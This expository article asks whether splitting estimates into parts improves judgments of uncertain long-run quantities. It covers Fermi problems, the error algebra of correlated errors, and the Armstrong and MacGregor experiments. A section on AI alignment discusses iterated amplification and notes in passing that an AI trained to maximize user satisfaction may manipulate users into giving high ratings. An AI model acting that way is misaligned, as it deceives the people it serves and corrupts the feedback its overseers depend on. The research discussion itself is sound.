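# Does Breaking Estimates into Parts Improve Judgments of Uncertain Long-Run Quantities?

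## What it means to decompose an estimate, and why it matters for judging distant outcomes

Judgmental decomposition means estimating an uncertain number or probability by splitting the question into parts, estimating each part and combining the answers. Forecasters, engineers and intelligence analysts use it when they have no data on what they want to estimate but have some idea about its parts. The result is a *decomposed estimate*. The alternative is a *holistic estimate*, which a person makes without explicitly splitting the question. Many studies call this a direct or global estimate.

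The usual textbook example comes from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his students how many piano tuners there were in Chicago. One worked answer, printed in the magazine Outlook Business, starts from a guess that 2.5 million people live in the city, the midpoint of a range from 1.5 to 3.5 million. One person in a hundred might own a piano, and schools, bars and concert halls might double that, which gives two pianos per hundred people, or 50,000 in all. If each piano needs tuning once a year and a tuning takes two hours, the city needs 100,000 hours of tuning a year. A tuner works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks and loses a fifth of that time to travel, which leaves 1,600 hours. Dividing 100,000 by 1,600 gives 62.5 tuners.

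Someone answering holistically might say 200 and be able to explain only that it seemed about right. That number may be the better one, but it gives a critic no steps to check. With the decomposed estimate, anyone who knows how often people actually tune their pianos can correct the once-a-year guess and recalculate. Outlook Business also makes the stronger claim that the worked answer tends to be more accurate than the first number that comes to mind, which needs its own empirical evidence.

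Even this estimate is hard to check. The psychologist Daniel Levitin found 83 listings for piano tuners in the Chicago yellow pages, but many were duplicates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* reports 350 instrument repairers and tuners in the Chicago metropolitan area, but that figure covers all instruments, includes the suburbs, and excludes the self-employed. WageDex's *Musical Instrument Repairers and Tuners in Chicago-Naperville-Elgin*, an unofficial copy of the same series, reports 150 for May 2025.

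Others have reached different answers. NASA's *Fermi's Piano Tuner Problem* gives 150 tuners, and *The art of guessing* (2014), an article in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, gives about 34.

| Version | Population | Pianos | Tunings per tuner per year | Tuners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook Business | 2.5 million | 50,000 | 800 | 62.5 |
| NASA | 3 million | 150,000 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Plus | 2.7 million | 33,750 | 1,000 | 33.75 |

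Nearly all of the difference between 34 and 150 comes from one input. NASA assumes one family in five owns a piano, and Plus assumes one in twenty.

### Multiplying, adding and conditioning

In *Decision Analysis* (1968), the decision theorist Howard Raiffa wrote that the spirit of decision analysis is to "divide and conquer: Decompose a complex problem into ...", think clearly about each of those, and then paste the analyses together with "a logical glue" (quoted in Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975, *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*). The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence used the same passage in a text on intelligence analysis, as a remedy for complexity. A problem with four variables has six possible relationships between pairs of them, and one with eight has 28.

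In studies of judgment, *recomposition* is the step that combines the part estimates into one answer. It can be a formula or a further judgment by someone who has looked at the parts. Which formula applies depends on how the estimator split the question.

In a *multiplicative decomposition* the target is a product of factors:

target = factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor n

A person's yearly spending on coffee is cups per day times price per cup times 365. The piano-tuner estimate is also multiplicative, even though it involves division, because dividing by a number is the same as multiplying by its inverse. Armstrong and colleagues broke down the number of American high-school dropouts in 1969 into the population times the percentage of people in school, times the percentage of those who were in high school, times the percentage of those who dropped out.

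In an *additive decomposition* the target is a sum of segments:

target = segment 1 + segment 2 + … + segment n

An additive decomposition, which some authors call "segmented", breaks a quantity into parts that add up to the total. For example, the cost of a holiday is travel plus lodging plus food plus extras. Many estimates mix adding and multiplying. To estimate American tobacco production, Armstrong and colleagues asked separately about cigarettes, pipes, cigars and chewing tobacco. For each, they asked what share of people used it, how much they used per day and how many units made up a pound.

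A *conditional decomposition* computes a probability from the probability of some other event, together with the target's probability if that event happens and if it does not:

P(target) = P(event) × P(target, given the event) + P(no event) × P(target, given no event)

Suppose the chance of rain on Saturday is 30%, and a picnic has a 10% chance of going ahead if it rains and a 90% chance if it stays dry. Then the chance of a picnic is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 66%. The same method works for quantities. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) describes forecasters who estimate the average value of a quantity under each of several events and weight those averages by how likely the events are. The events must not overlap and must cover every possibility, or the weights will not add up to one.

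None of these formulas can add information that is missing from the estimates of the parts. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends decomposition only where people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It adds that estimates made by multiplying parts together are especially sensitive to correlated errors in those parts.

### Accuracy, calibration and agreement

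For quantities, the studies mostly measure accuracy with the *error ratio*, which Armstrong and colleagues call the accuracy ratio. It is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller:

error ratio = max(estimate, truth) / min(estimate, truth)

A perfect answer scores 1. If the truth is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both score 5. Against Levitin's 83 listings, taken at face value, the three piano-tuner estimates score 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5. The ratio makes errors comparable across questions whose answers range from dozens to billions, and it gives estimators no reason to shade their answers high or low.

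For probabilities of yes-or-no events the common measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Some forecasting tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score.)

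*Calibration* is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. The piano-tuner calculation in Outlook Business uses a range that its author is 90% sure contains the population of Chicago. If a well-calibrated person gave a hundred such ranges, about ninety would contain the true value. One range is not enough to tell whether someone is well calibrated.

*Agreement* is simply how close different judges come to one another.

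A method can easily deliver one of these qualities without the others. Take a town where it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but almost useless, with a Brier score of 0.21. A colleague who says 80% before every wet day and 20% before every dry one is far more accurate, with a score of 0.04. But she is badly calibrated, because rain follows her 80% forecasts every time, so she should be much more confident.

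The piano tuner estimates show that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the writer at Plus had borrowed NASA's assumption that one family in five owns a piano, the Plus estimate would have been 135 tuners, close to NASA's 150, but this agreement would have told us nothing new about pianos in Chicago. A shared worksheet can produce the same kind of agreement among a panel of experts. Estimates can also disagree and still be well calibrated. The Plus writer is fairly sure that the number lies between 10 and 100, while NASA puts its own likely error at no more than a factor of 2 or 3, which at its widest means a range from 50 to 450. Each estimate falls outside the other's range, but both ranges would be right if Chicago had 70 tuners.

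Agreement is a poor stand-in for accuracy, but it is attractive when outcomes are decades away because it is the only one of these benefits that anyone can measure in the meantime.

### Why AI alignment researchers care

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, face this old question because of how AI systems are trained. Developers train many systems by having a person or a program score what the system does, then adjusting the system to raise the score. This method breaks down when the consequences that matter take years to appear. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Developers could try to train an AI on the long-run results of transit systems, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive.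 User-reported satisfaction is quicker to measure, but a system that maximizes it may manipulate users into giving high ratings. The remaining option is to have someone estimate the consequences in advance and to train the AI on that estimate. David Lindner described one method of this kind on AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI risk, in which training rewards the AI for plans that a human can understand and judges to be good. If the human misjudges a plan's consequences, the AI learns that mistake.

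Paul Christiano proposed *iterated amplification* as a way to get better judgments than an unaided human can give. A human receives a question and thinks of subquestions that would help answer it. Copies of the current AI model answer the subquestions, and the human uses their answers to answer the original question. Developers train the model to predict the whole team's answers, which makes each copy a better assistant, and then repeat the cycle with the stronger team. In the transit example, the human might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The copies could split these questions further, down to likely ridership or the cost of comparable projects. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the basic step more loosely, as a human answering a question with access to a model. An *amplified overseer* is a human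 or model who judges an AI system's actions with the help of many such assistants.

All of this assumes, as Christiano and colleagues state openly, that a human who coordinates several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone. The division of labor can be wasteful, since ten copies that together perform 10% better than one are enough to supply a useful training signal. In support, they point to human organizations, which often outperform individuals. They acknowledge that their experiments do not test the assumption. The tasks were five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes, and a hand-written program did the decomposing in place of a human. They also concede that dividing an interesting problem into pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole.

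A more serious worry than inefficiency is that, for some questions, the subanswers could make the final answer worse. Christiano and colleagues expect a model that has seen the subanswers to outperform one that has not, and this seems right as long as the model gives bad subanswers little weight. It can learn which ones to discount when outcomes are known quickly, but it has little to learn from when they take ten years.

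### The question and the evidence on it

If the same judge has the same information and puts in the same effort, is a decomposed estimate of a distant outcome more accurate than a holistic one?

Those conditions matter because comparisons often violate them. An expert's detailed model may beat a layman's guess only because the expert knows more. The questionnaire can also supply information. Armstrong and colleagues wrote the subquestions themselves, so the students who received them also learned what three academics thought the answer depends on. And four subquestions take longer to answer than one question, so a fair test compares decomposition with other uses of the extra time, such as collecting several holistic guesses and combining them. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) illustrates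 this with four people who guess the height of the Eiffel Tower at 100, 200, 500 and 800 meters. They could discard the highest and lowest guesses and average the rest, or they could reason that the tower resembles a building of 100 stories at 3.5 meters each. Both methods give 350 meters, which is off by 26 meters.

Laboratory experiments offer the cleanest comparisons because researchers can look up the answers and randomly assign people to either method, but their results vary. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, report that multiplicative decomposition helped on problems with extreme and uncertain values but not on others, while *Fermi problems as tools for understanding number generation and Benford’s law* reports no support for the expected gain in accuracy. Business forecasts and project estimates involve real stakes and people who know the work. Forecasting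 tournaments score thousands of probability judgments on world events, and researchers have recently asked language models similar questions, with and without subquestions.

Most of these studies use outcomes that can be checked immediately or within about a year. Properly testing decomposition on thirty-year outcomes requires either waiting thirty years or finding old forecasts that include both a holistic estimate and estimates of the parts. Few long-run estimates of any kind have been checked against actual outcomes, so the case for decomposing questions about the distant future depends largely on whether results from short-run questions carry over.

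## When splitting an estimate reduces error: the arithmetic

Multiplying several rough guesses can give a more accurate estimate than guessing the whole quantity directly, provided the guesses are accurate enough and their errors don't all go in the same direction. Simple algebra shows how accurate they need to be. The same algebra applies to the number of piano tuners this year and the size of the world economy in 2080, although the sizes of the errors are much harder to learn for 2080.

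### The condition for a product

Take a target that is the product of several factors. Measure the error in each estimate as the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value. An estimate ten times too high then has an error of 1, one ten times too low has an error of −1, and a perfect one has an error of 0. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, so the error in the recomposed estimate is the sum of the errors in its parts:

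error of the product = error 1 + error 2 + … + error n

A part that is three times too high cancels one that is three times too low.

Across many questions of the same kind these errors vary. Their standard deviation, σ, measures the spread, and the variance is its square. If the errors average zero, so that the estimator has no general tendency to go high or low, the method with the smaller variance is the more accurate. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Covariance is positive when two errors tend to go the same way and negative when they tend to go opposite ways. Decomposition therefore wins when

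σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ² + 2 × (sum of the covariances of all pairs) < σ² of the holistic estimate

Suppose a holistic estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten, which is a standard deviation of 1.0 in log10 units. The estimator then splits the question into five parts to be multiplied together, and is typically wrong by a factor of two on each, a standard deviation of 0.3. If the five errors are independent, the product has a variance of 5 × 0.3² = 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.67. Splitting has therefore reduced the typical error from a factor of ten to a factor of 4.7.

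If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, each of the ten pairs among the five parts has a covariance of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, and twice their sum is 0.9. Adding the five variances of 0.09 gives a total variance of 1.35 and a standard deviation of 1.16. Splitting the question then makes the estimate worse, even though each part is still far easier to estimate than the whole.

| Correlation between the parts' errors | Standard deviation of the product | Typical error factor |
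|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 7.9 |
| 0.31 (break-even) | 1.00 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 32 |

Splitting an estimate into n equally uncertain parts stops reducing error when the correlation between the parts' errors reaches (H ÷ (n × P) − 1) ÷ (n − 1), where H is the variance of the holistic estimate and P is the variance of one part. Here that is (1 ÷ 0.45 − 1) ÷ 4, or about 0.31.

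MacGregor and Armstrong state the same requirements in words. The target should be hard to estimate, the relative errors in the parts should be smaller than the error in the target, and the parts' errors should not have strong positive correlations. Negative correlations are better because the errors offset each other. They admit that these conditions are hard to turn into a practical test.

One of MacGregor and Armstrong's own questions, on how many Argentines immigrate to the United States each year, shows what happens when the conditions fail. The middle half of people's holistic answers covered a range of 1.00, counted in digits, and the range for each part was just as wide. After recomposition, the range was 2.14. The parts were no easier to estimate than the whole, and MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that the errors were not independent either. However, the range measures only how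 much people's answers differed from each other, not how far they were from the true number.

Dividing by an overestimate makes the result too low, which can offset an overestimate in the numerator. The piano-tuner calculation divides the number of tunings the city needs by the number one tuner can do, so someone who overestimates both by 20% still gets the right answer. An estimator who worries about guessing too high in general is safer with a formula that has some of the guesses in the denominator.

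### Where the gain comes from

Splitting an estimate can help most when the holistic guess is very poor. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of estimating the yearly circulation of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. People are likely to say they have no idea, but most would agree that it is more than 1,000 and less than 100 million. That range spans five orders of magnitude, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. There is almost no room to improve an estimate of a well-known number, such as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

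MIT OpenCourseWare's *Art of approximation* (2008) gives an instructor's own ranges for annual oil imports. Guessing directly, he would have been 95% sure only that the answer lay between a million and a trillion barrels, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 powers of ten. After splitting the question, he would have been surprised to be off by more than a factor of ten in either direction. If that is also a 95% range, the standard deviation fell to about 0.5 powers of ten, and the variance fell to a ninth. His estimate came within 10% of the true value. However, this is one question that turned out well, and the ranges reflect one person's confidence, which can increase without any gain in accuracy.

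*The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* (2021) attributes part of the success of these estimates to "variance-reduction through judicious subestimates". The subestimates must be judicious because adding parts does not by itself reduce variance. In the example above, replacing one part with two helps only if the new pair together has less error than the old part. If the two errors are independent and equal in size, each new part needs a standard deviation below 0.21, a typical error factor of about 1.6. Splitting gains little when one part is nearly as uncertain as the original question. If four parts have standard deviations of 0.1 and the fifth has 0.9, the product has a standard deviation of 0.92, hardly better than the holistic estimate's 1.0. The piano-tuner estimates are uneven in this way, because piano ownership is the hard part to estimate.

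The most reliable gain comes from a part that the estimator can look up. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, replacing one of the five guesses with a known value reduces the standard deviation from 1.16 to 0.95, which makes decomposition more accurate than the holistic estimate again. The question about Argentine immigrants included the population of the United States as a part, and the median answer was off by a factor of almost two. Anyone making the estimate in practice would have used the census figure. A holistic estimator could also be given that figure, but might not know how to use it.

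### Errors that all go the same way

The calculations so far assume errors that average zero. A consistent tendency to guess high or low is a bias, and biases compound when the parts are multiplied. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, two parts that are each 20% too high make the result 44% too high. With five such parts, the result is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times the true value. A reviewer who checked each part separately might miss the problem, since 20% is a small error for a guess.

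An estimator who is too optimistic about every part of every question is biased, while one who is too optimistic about all the parts of some questions and too pessimistic about all the parts of others has strongly correlated errors but no bias on average. The mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, accounts for both problems. In the five-part example with otherwise independent errors, overestimating each part by 20% raises the typical error from 0.67 to 0.78, which is still better than the holistic 1.0. Each part would have to be about 40% too high before the advantage disappeared, assuming that the holistic estimate has no bias of its own. MacGregor and Armstrong expected holistic estimates of very large numbers to be biased, because people without a feel for billions may substitute a more reasonable-looking figure.

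Errors grow less when estimates are added than when they are multiplied. If five budget items are each estimated 20% too high, the total is also 20% too high. If the items are equally large and have independent errors of about 50% each, the total has an error of about 22%, because overestimates partly offset underestimates.

Errors compound when probabilities are multiplied, as they do in other products. Suppose a project succeeds only if all six of its steps succeed, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have worked. The project's true chance of success is 0.9⁶, or 53%. A cautious forecaster who says 80% for each step arrives at 26%. Over many such projects, her average Brier score would be 0.32, worse than the 0.25 she would get by always forecasting 50%. It is disputed whether people who multiply probabilities usually err in this direction, and the experiments on probabilities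 address that question.

### What a long horizon adds

An economy that grows by 2% a year is 2.7 times as large after 50 years, and one that grows by 3% is 4.4 times as large. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6 after 50 years and 2.7 after 100. A disagreement of one percentage point would hardly matter in a forecast for next year, but over 100 years it produces a gap larger than the factor of two that the earlier example used as the typical error for a whole part.

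The cause is again correlated errors. A 50-year growth forecast is a product of 50 yearly factors, and a forecaster who assumes the wrong constant rate makes the same error in all of them. If the yearly errors were independent and typically one percentage point each, most of them would cancel, and the 50-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of only 1.07. Independent errors accumulate with the square root of the number of years, whereas a persistent error accumulates in proportion to the number of years.

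One wrong assumption can also enter several parts at once. Take the choice between two transit systems from the previous section, and suppose that a planner estimates the value of one of them in its fiftieth year as the number of trips times the value of a trip. If she expects both to rise in line with incomes, her guess about income growth enters the product twice. A growth rate of 3% where the truth is 2% then makes the answer 2.7 times too high instead of 1.6. Her worksheet has two lines that look like separate judgments, and they contain the same mistake. (Some shared mistakes drop out when a judge only has to compare two plans, which matters for AI overseers.)

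A one-step guess of the transit system's value also depends on how rich people will be, so it will be less accurate for 50 years ahead than for five. If a longer horizon doubled every error, in the parts and in the holistic estimate, the break-even correlation would still be 0.31, because it depends only on the ratio between those errors. A longer horizon hurts decomposition in particular when it raises the correlation between the parts, as it can through persistent growth rates or shared assumptions.

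For short-run questions, researchers can test whether splitting reduces error by collecting estimates of the parts and the whole, looking up the answers, and calculating the variances, covariances and biases. Forecasters can also correct for a known bias. For outcomes decades away, researchers can measure only how much the judges disagree, which leaves out any errors the judges share.

### Splitting by what might happen

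Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, studied the random error in probabilities that people reach by conditional decomposition. Random error is the scatter in someone's judgments, as opposed to a consistent bias. They expressed the random error of the recomposed probability in terms of the properties of the component judgments, and compared the method with direct assessment by the percentage change in error. They first derived their results under restrictive assumptions, then relaxed some of them.

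The picnic example shows how the parts contribute. The chance of rain was p = 0.3, and the picnic had a chance of a = 0.1 if it rained and b = 0.9 if it stayed dry. When the errors are small and independent, the variance of the answer is approximately

p² × σ²(a) + (1 − p)² × σ²(b) + (a − b)² × σ²(p)

If all three judgments have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the answer's standard deviation is 11 points, slightly worse than that of a direct guess with a standard deviation of 10. More than half of the variance comes from p, the chance of rain, because the picnic depends heavily on the weather. If a good weather forecast cuts the error in p to 3 points, the error in the answer falls to 8 points.

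Low random error does not guarantee accuracy. If the forecaster overstates the picnic's chances by 5 points in both kinds of weather, the answer will be 5 points too high however consistent she is. In a product, the bias would compound. Kleinmuntz, in *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment*, planned experiments to estimate systematic and random error separately, and described the critical question as whether the procedure leads to better probabilities at all. Ravinder and Kleinmuntz, in *Random error in additive decompositions of multiattribute utility*, applied the random-error analysis to ratings made by adding scores, such as an apartment's scores for rent, size and location. They again compared the result with a holistic rating and looked for the conditions under which splitting makes people more consistent.

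The choice of events also matters. Splitting the picnic question by whether it rains makes the remaining questions easier, but splitting it by whether the local football team wins does not. In the model in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis* (Andradóttir and Bier, 1998), the choice of events affects both the average outcome under each event and how much the outcome can still vary once the event has happened. The paper identifies conditions under which highly informative events are better than less informative ones. Its results agree with the usual advice of decision analysts when the estimator knows the probabilities of the events fairly precisely. They also resemble the rules for stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides a population into groups of similar people and samples each group separately. Imprecise probabilities weaken the case for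 informative events because, in the picnic formula, any error in p matters more the further apart a and b are. The most informative events for a forecast of the world in 50 years, such as a major war, also have probabilities that are hard to judge.

### How many parts to use

In the simplest calculation, adding more scenarios always reduces error. Suppose a forecaster considers k equally likely scenarios, and her estimate for each is as good as her holistic estimate, with independent errors. Averaging the k estimates divides the error variance by k, so using four scenarios halves the typical error.

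The calculation assumes that nothing else changes as the number of scenarios grows. In *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997), Andradóttir and Bier wrote that earlier analyses had made similar assumptions, holding constant how informative the events were and how precisely people could estimate the probabilities and the conditional averages. They objected that this is unreasonable, and for some of these quantities mathematically impossible. Someone could underestimate a 50% probability by 20 points, but she could not underestimate each of twenty 5% probabilities by that much, because probabilities cannot be negative. Added scenarios also tend to be less informative. Separating boom years from recessions may explain a great deal about a company's sales, leaving much less for a twentieth scenario to explain.

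Limited effort can also reduce the gain from averaging. If a forecaster divides one hour among the scenarios, and the variance of each estimate rises in proportion to the number of scenarios, the gain disappears entirely. Any error in the scenarios' probabilities then makes the overall estimate worse, with no gain to offset it.

Andradóttir and Bier replaced the constants with models of how each quantity might depend on the number of events, concentrating on small numbers because those are the most likely in practice. Depending on the model, decomposition was never worthwhile, always worthwhile, or worthwhile only near the best number of events. Earlier work had not found a case where it was always worthwhile. In the third case, a forecaster can start with a sensible split, then split too far and end up with a worse estimate than a one-step guess. Mosleh and Bier (1992) gave a similar warning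 about estimates built from factors in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, with examples in which the wrong amount of splitting led to significant inaccuracies.

The organizer of an expert panel can average the experts' answers on each part and then recompose, or recompose each expert's answer and then average. Baker and Olaleye (2013), in *Combining Experts*, found that averaging first produced smaller and less variable errors. The difference could be quite small on average in their simulation, but in an application to real data it was sometimes large enough to matter for individual decisions. If the estimate is a product of its parts, the order makes no difference when the organizer uses geometric means, because taking a geometric mean amounts to averaging logarithms. In either order, averaging removes only the errors that the experts do not share.

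### Errors outside the parts

Even perfect estimates of the parts can give a wrong answer. A 1992 National Science Foundation research summary on the safety of nuclear plants and spacecraft distinguishes parameter error, modeling error and aggregation error. The variance condition deals only with parameter error, which is error in the numbers that go into a model. Aggregation error can arise when a model is so coarse that it ignores evidence available at a finer level. For example, the space shuttle had flown 23 times without an accident before the Challenger disaster, which looked like growing evidence of reliability. But on 6 of those flights, engineers had found erosion in the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Splitting the estimate to include the seals would have brought in this evidence and shown that a substantial risk remained.

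Recombining the parts can introduce its own error. If a job needs 100 hours of work and the team will supply either 2 or 8 hours a day with equal probability, dividing by the average of 5 gives 20 days. But the job will take either 50 days or 12.5 days, which average about 31. *Making better estimates with scarce information* calculates the size of this error for a common pattern of uncertainty, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. When the top of the divisor's 90% range is twice the bottom, dividing by a single best guess understates the average result by 4.3%. When the top is ten times the bottom, it understates it by 39%. Estimators can avoid this error by carrying the whole range through the calculation, although intuitive ranges are prone to personal bias.

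An incomplete list of parts is a modeling error, and it is much harder to repair than an error in one of the listed parts. Without its allowance for schools, bars and concert halls, the piano-tuner calculation in Outlook Business would have given 31 tuners instead of 62.5, and more research into Chicago's population or how often people tune their pianos would not have corrected the omission. More careful work on the listed parts can even make matters worse by narrowing the range around the wrong number.

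Whether a forgotten part makes an estimate too high or too low depends on the formula. Forgetting a cost makes a budget too low, and forgetting one way a machine can fail makes its estimated risk too low, but forgetting a step in a chain makes the estimated chance of success too high. Suppose the project with six steps at 90% also needs a permit that has an even chance of approval. Its true chance of success is 27%, but a forecaster who judges all six steps perfectly and forgets the permit will say 53%.

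Adding a line for "everything else" makes the list complete, but the estimator has to fill it in with a holistic guess about things she could not name. That item may be small in next year's budget, but it could be larger than all the others for a project that has to work for 50 years.

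## Laboratory experiments on estimating quantities

When the answer to a question is in an almanac, researchers can test whether people know the parts of the question better than the whole. In a typical experiment, they choose a quantity that few people know and compare direct and decomposed estimates of it with the published value.

### Polaroid film and postcards

Armstrong and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with 151 students at the Wharton School in Philadelphia. They asked how many families lived in the United States in 1970 (57 million), how many students dropped out of high school in 1969 (2.69 million), how many packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970 (51 million), and how many pounds of tobacco the country produced in 1969 (1.8 billion). The last question was about a contest in which a radio station and a chewing-gum company offered a free rock concert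 to the Philadelphia high school that sent in the most handwritten postcards advertising the gum. The answer was 66.5 million postcards. The researchers expected the questions to get harder in that order, and six other students who ranked them by difficulty agreed.

About half of each class answered the questions directly, and the other half estimated parts. Two of the researchers and another professor had chosen the parts without knowing the true answers. They looked for parts that people would know fairly well and that mattered about equally, and they relied heavily on percentages, which cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100. For the film question the formula was

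packs of color film = population ÷ family size × share of families with a camera × share of those with a Polaroid × packs per Polaroid owner × share of film that was color

A student might have guessed 200 million people, 3.5 people per family, 80% of families with a camera, 30% of those with a Polaroid, four packs of film a year for each Polaroid family, and 90% of packs in color. These guesses give 49 million packs of color film a year, which is close to the true figure, and the student could make all six without any sense of how much film a whole country uses.

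The students took part in three groups under different conditions. The table gives the median error ratio for the direct answers, then for the decomposed ones.

| Question | Group 1 | Group 2 (cash prizes) | Group 3 (told to use all 15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | not asked | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| Dropouts | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Polaroid film | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
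| Tobacco | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| Postcards | not asked | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

Decomposition did significantly better in nine of the 13 comparisons and worse in only one, where the difference was small (6.0 against 5.9). It also prevented many of the worst mistakes. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

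Extra effort may explain part of the gain from decomposition. Students in Group 3 had to use the full 15 minutes, and their direct answers on film and tobacco were much better than those of the other groups, which left less for decomposition to improve. However, the researchers also changed the wording and order of the questions for this group, so the extra time may not be the reason.

A large improvement can still leave an estimate useless. After decomposition, the typical answer to the postcard question was still wrong by a factor of more than 100, because students had to guess how many people entered the contest and how many cards each wrote. The original article misprinted the true answer as 66.5 billion, and MacGregor and Armstrong note that later papers repeated the misprint without anyone questioning it. They offer this as an example of how hard it is to think about extreme numbers.

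### How much help the estimator gets

The students in that experiment received two kinds of help: a list of relevant parts, and a formula for combining them. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring knowledge retrieval*, separated the two. They asked 16 questions, such as how many people work in American hospitals, and gave five groups different amounts of structure:

- Full algorithm: people estimated every part and combined the parts as instructed.
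- Partial algorithm: people estimated the same parts, then gave their own estimate of the target.
- List and estimate: people wrote their own list of relevant factors, estimated each one, then estimated the target.
- List: people wrote a list but did not have to estimate the items on it.
- No aid: people simply estimated the target.

Accuracy and agreement between people generally increased with the amount of structure. This supports decomposition, but it also shows how much the method depends on whoever designs it. The most successful group used an algorithm that the researchers had written, and *Structuring knowledge retrieval* acknowledges that people making practical estimates would have to write their own.

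MacGregor and Armstrong later reanalyzed these data, expecting decomposition to help most on questions whose answers were both extreme and uncertain. They counted an answer as extreme if it had more than seven digits, and measured uncertainty by how much people disagreed. Six of the 16 questions met both conditions, including those on gasoline, cigarettes and imported cars. On these, the typical error ratio was 99.3 for direct estimates and 3.0 for decomposed ones. On the five questions that met neither condition, including the numbers of doctors and marriages, decomposed estimates were slightly worse, with an error ratio of 2.3 against 1.8 for direct ones. MacGregor and Armstrong left out the other five questions, which fell in between.

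The 1975 data were less clear. On the three hardest questions, decomposition reduced the typical error ratio from 18.0 to 5.7, as expected. But it also helped on the dropout question, which has a seven-digit answer and did not count as extreme. MacGregor and Armstrong had also chosen their cutoff partly because it divided the 1988 questions into roughly equal groups, so the idea needed to be tested on new questions.

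### Ten new problems

For that test, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper. They randomly assigned each person to direct or decomposed versions of the problems and collected 1,078 estimates. Six of the ten problems had answers of seven digits or more, a cutoff they had lowered by one digit, and four had answers of four digits or fewer. In the last column of the table, a number above 1 means decomposition was more accurate.

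| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Direct error ratio | Decomposed error ratio | Direct ÷ decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 |
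| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown per year, world | 4.243 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |

Error fell on five of the six problems with very large answers and rose on three of the four others. Only five of the ten differences were statistically significant: the decreases in error for the coin, the area, car accidents and wheat, and the increase for Argentine immigrants.

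The most dramatic result, for car accidents, is inconsistent with the quartiles reported in the same article. A quarter of the decomposed answers were 1.2 million or lower, too low by a factor of 20 or more, and another quarter were 63 million or higher. With answers that scattered, the average error ratio could not be below about 2.5, so either the reported 1.86 or the quartiles must be wrong. Decomposition probably still reduced the error ratio greatly from 93.

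The article calculates "error reduction" by subtracting one error ratio from the other, which exaggerates both the improvement on large problems and the harm on small ones. A drop in the error ratio from 93.33 to 1.86 counts as a reduction of 91.47, although the ratio became 50 times smaller. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the median reduction of 19.78 on the six large problems as approximately a 20-fold improvement, but dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about 4-fold. On the four small problems, the reported 458% increase in error becomes about 50% when the ratios are divided.

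Measuring gains by subtraction also affects the 1975 claim that decomposition helps most on the hardest questions. In Group 2, the differences in error are almost identical, at 3.1 on the dropout question and 3.2 on the film question. Dividing the errors instead shows that error fell by a factor of 2.3 on the dropout question but only 1.5 on the film question, which was supposed to be harder.

### Why some of the problems got worse

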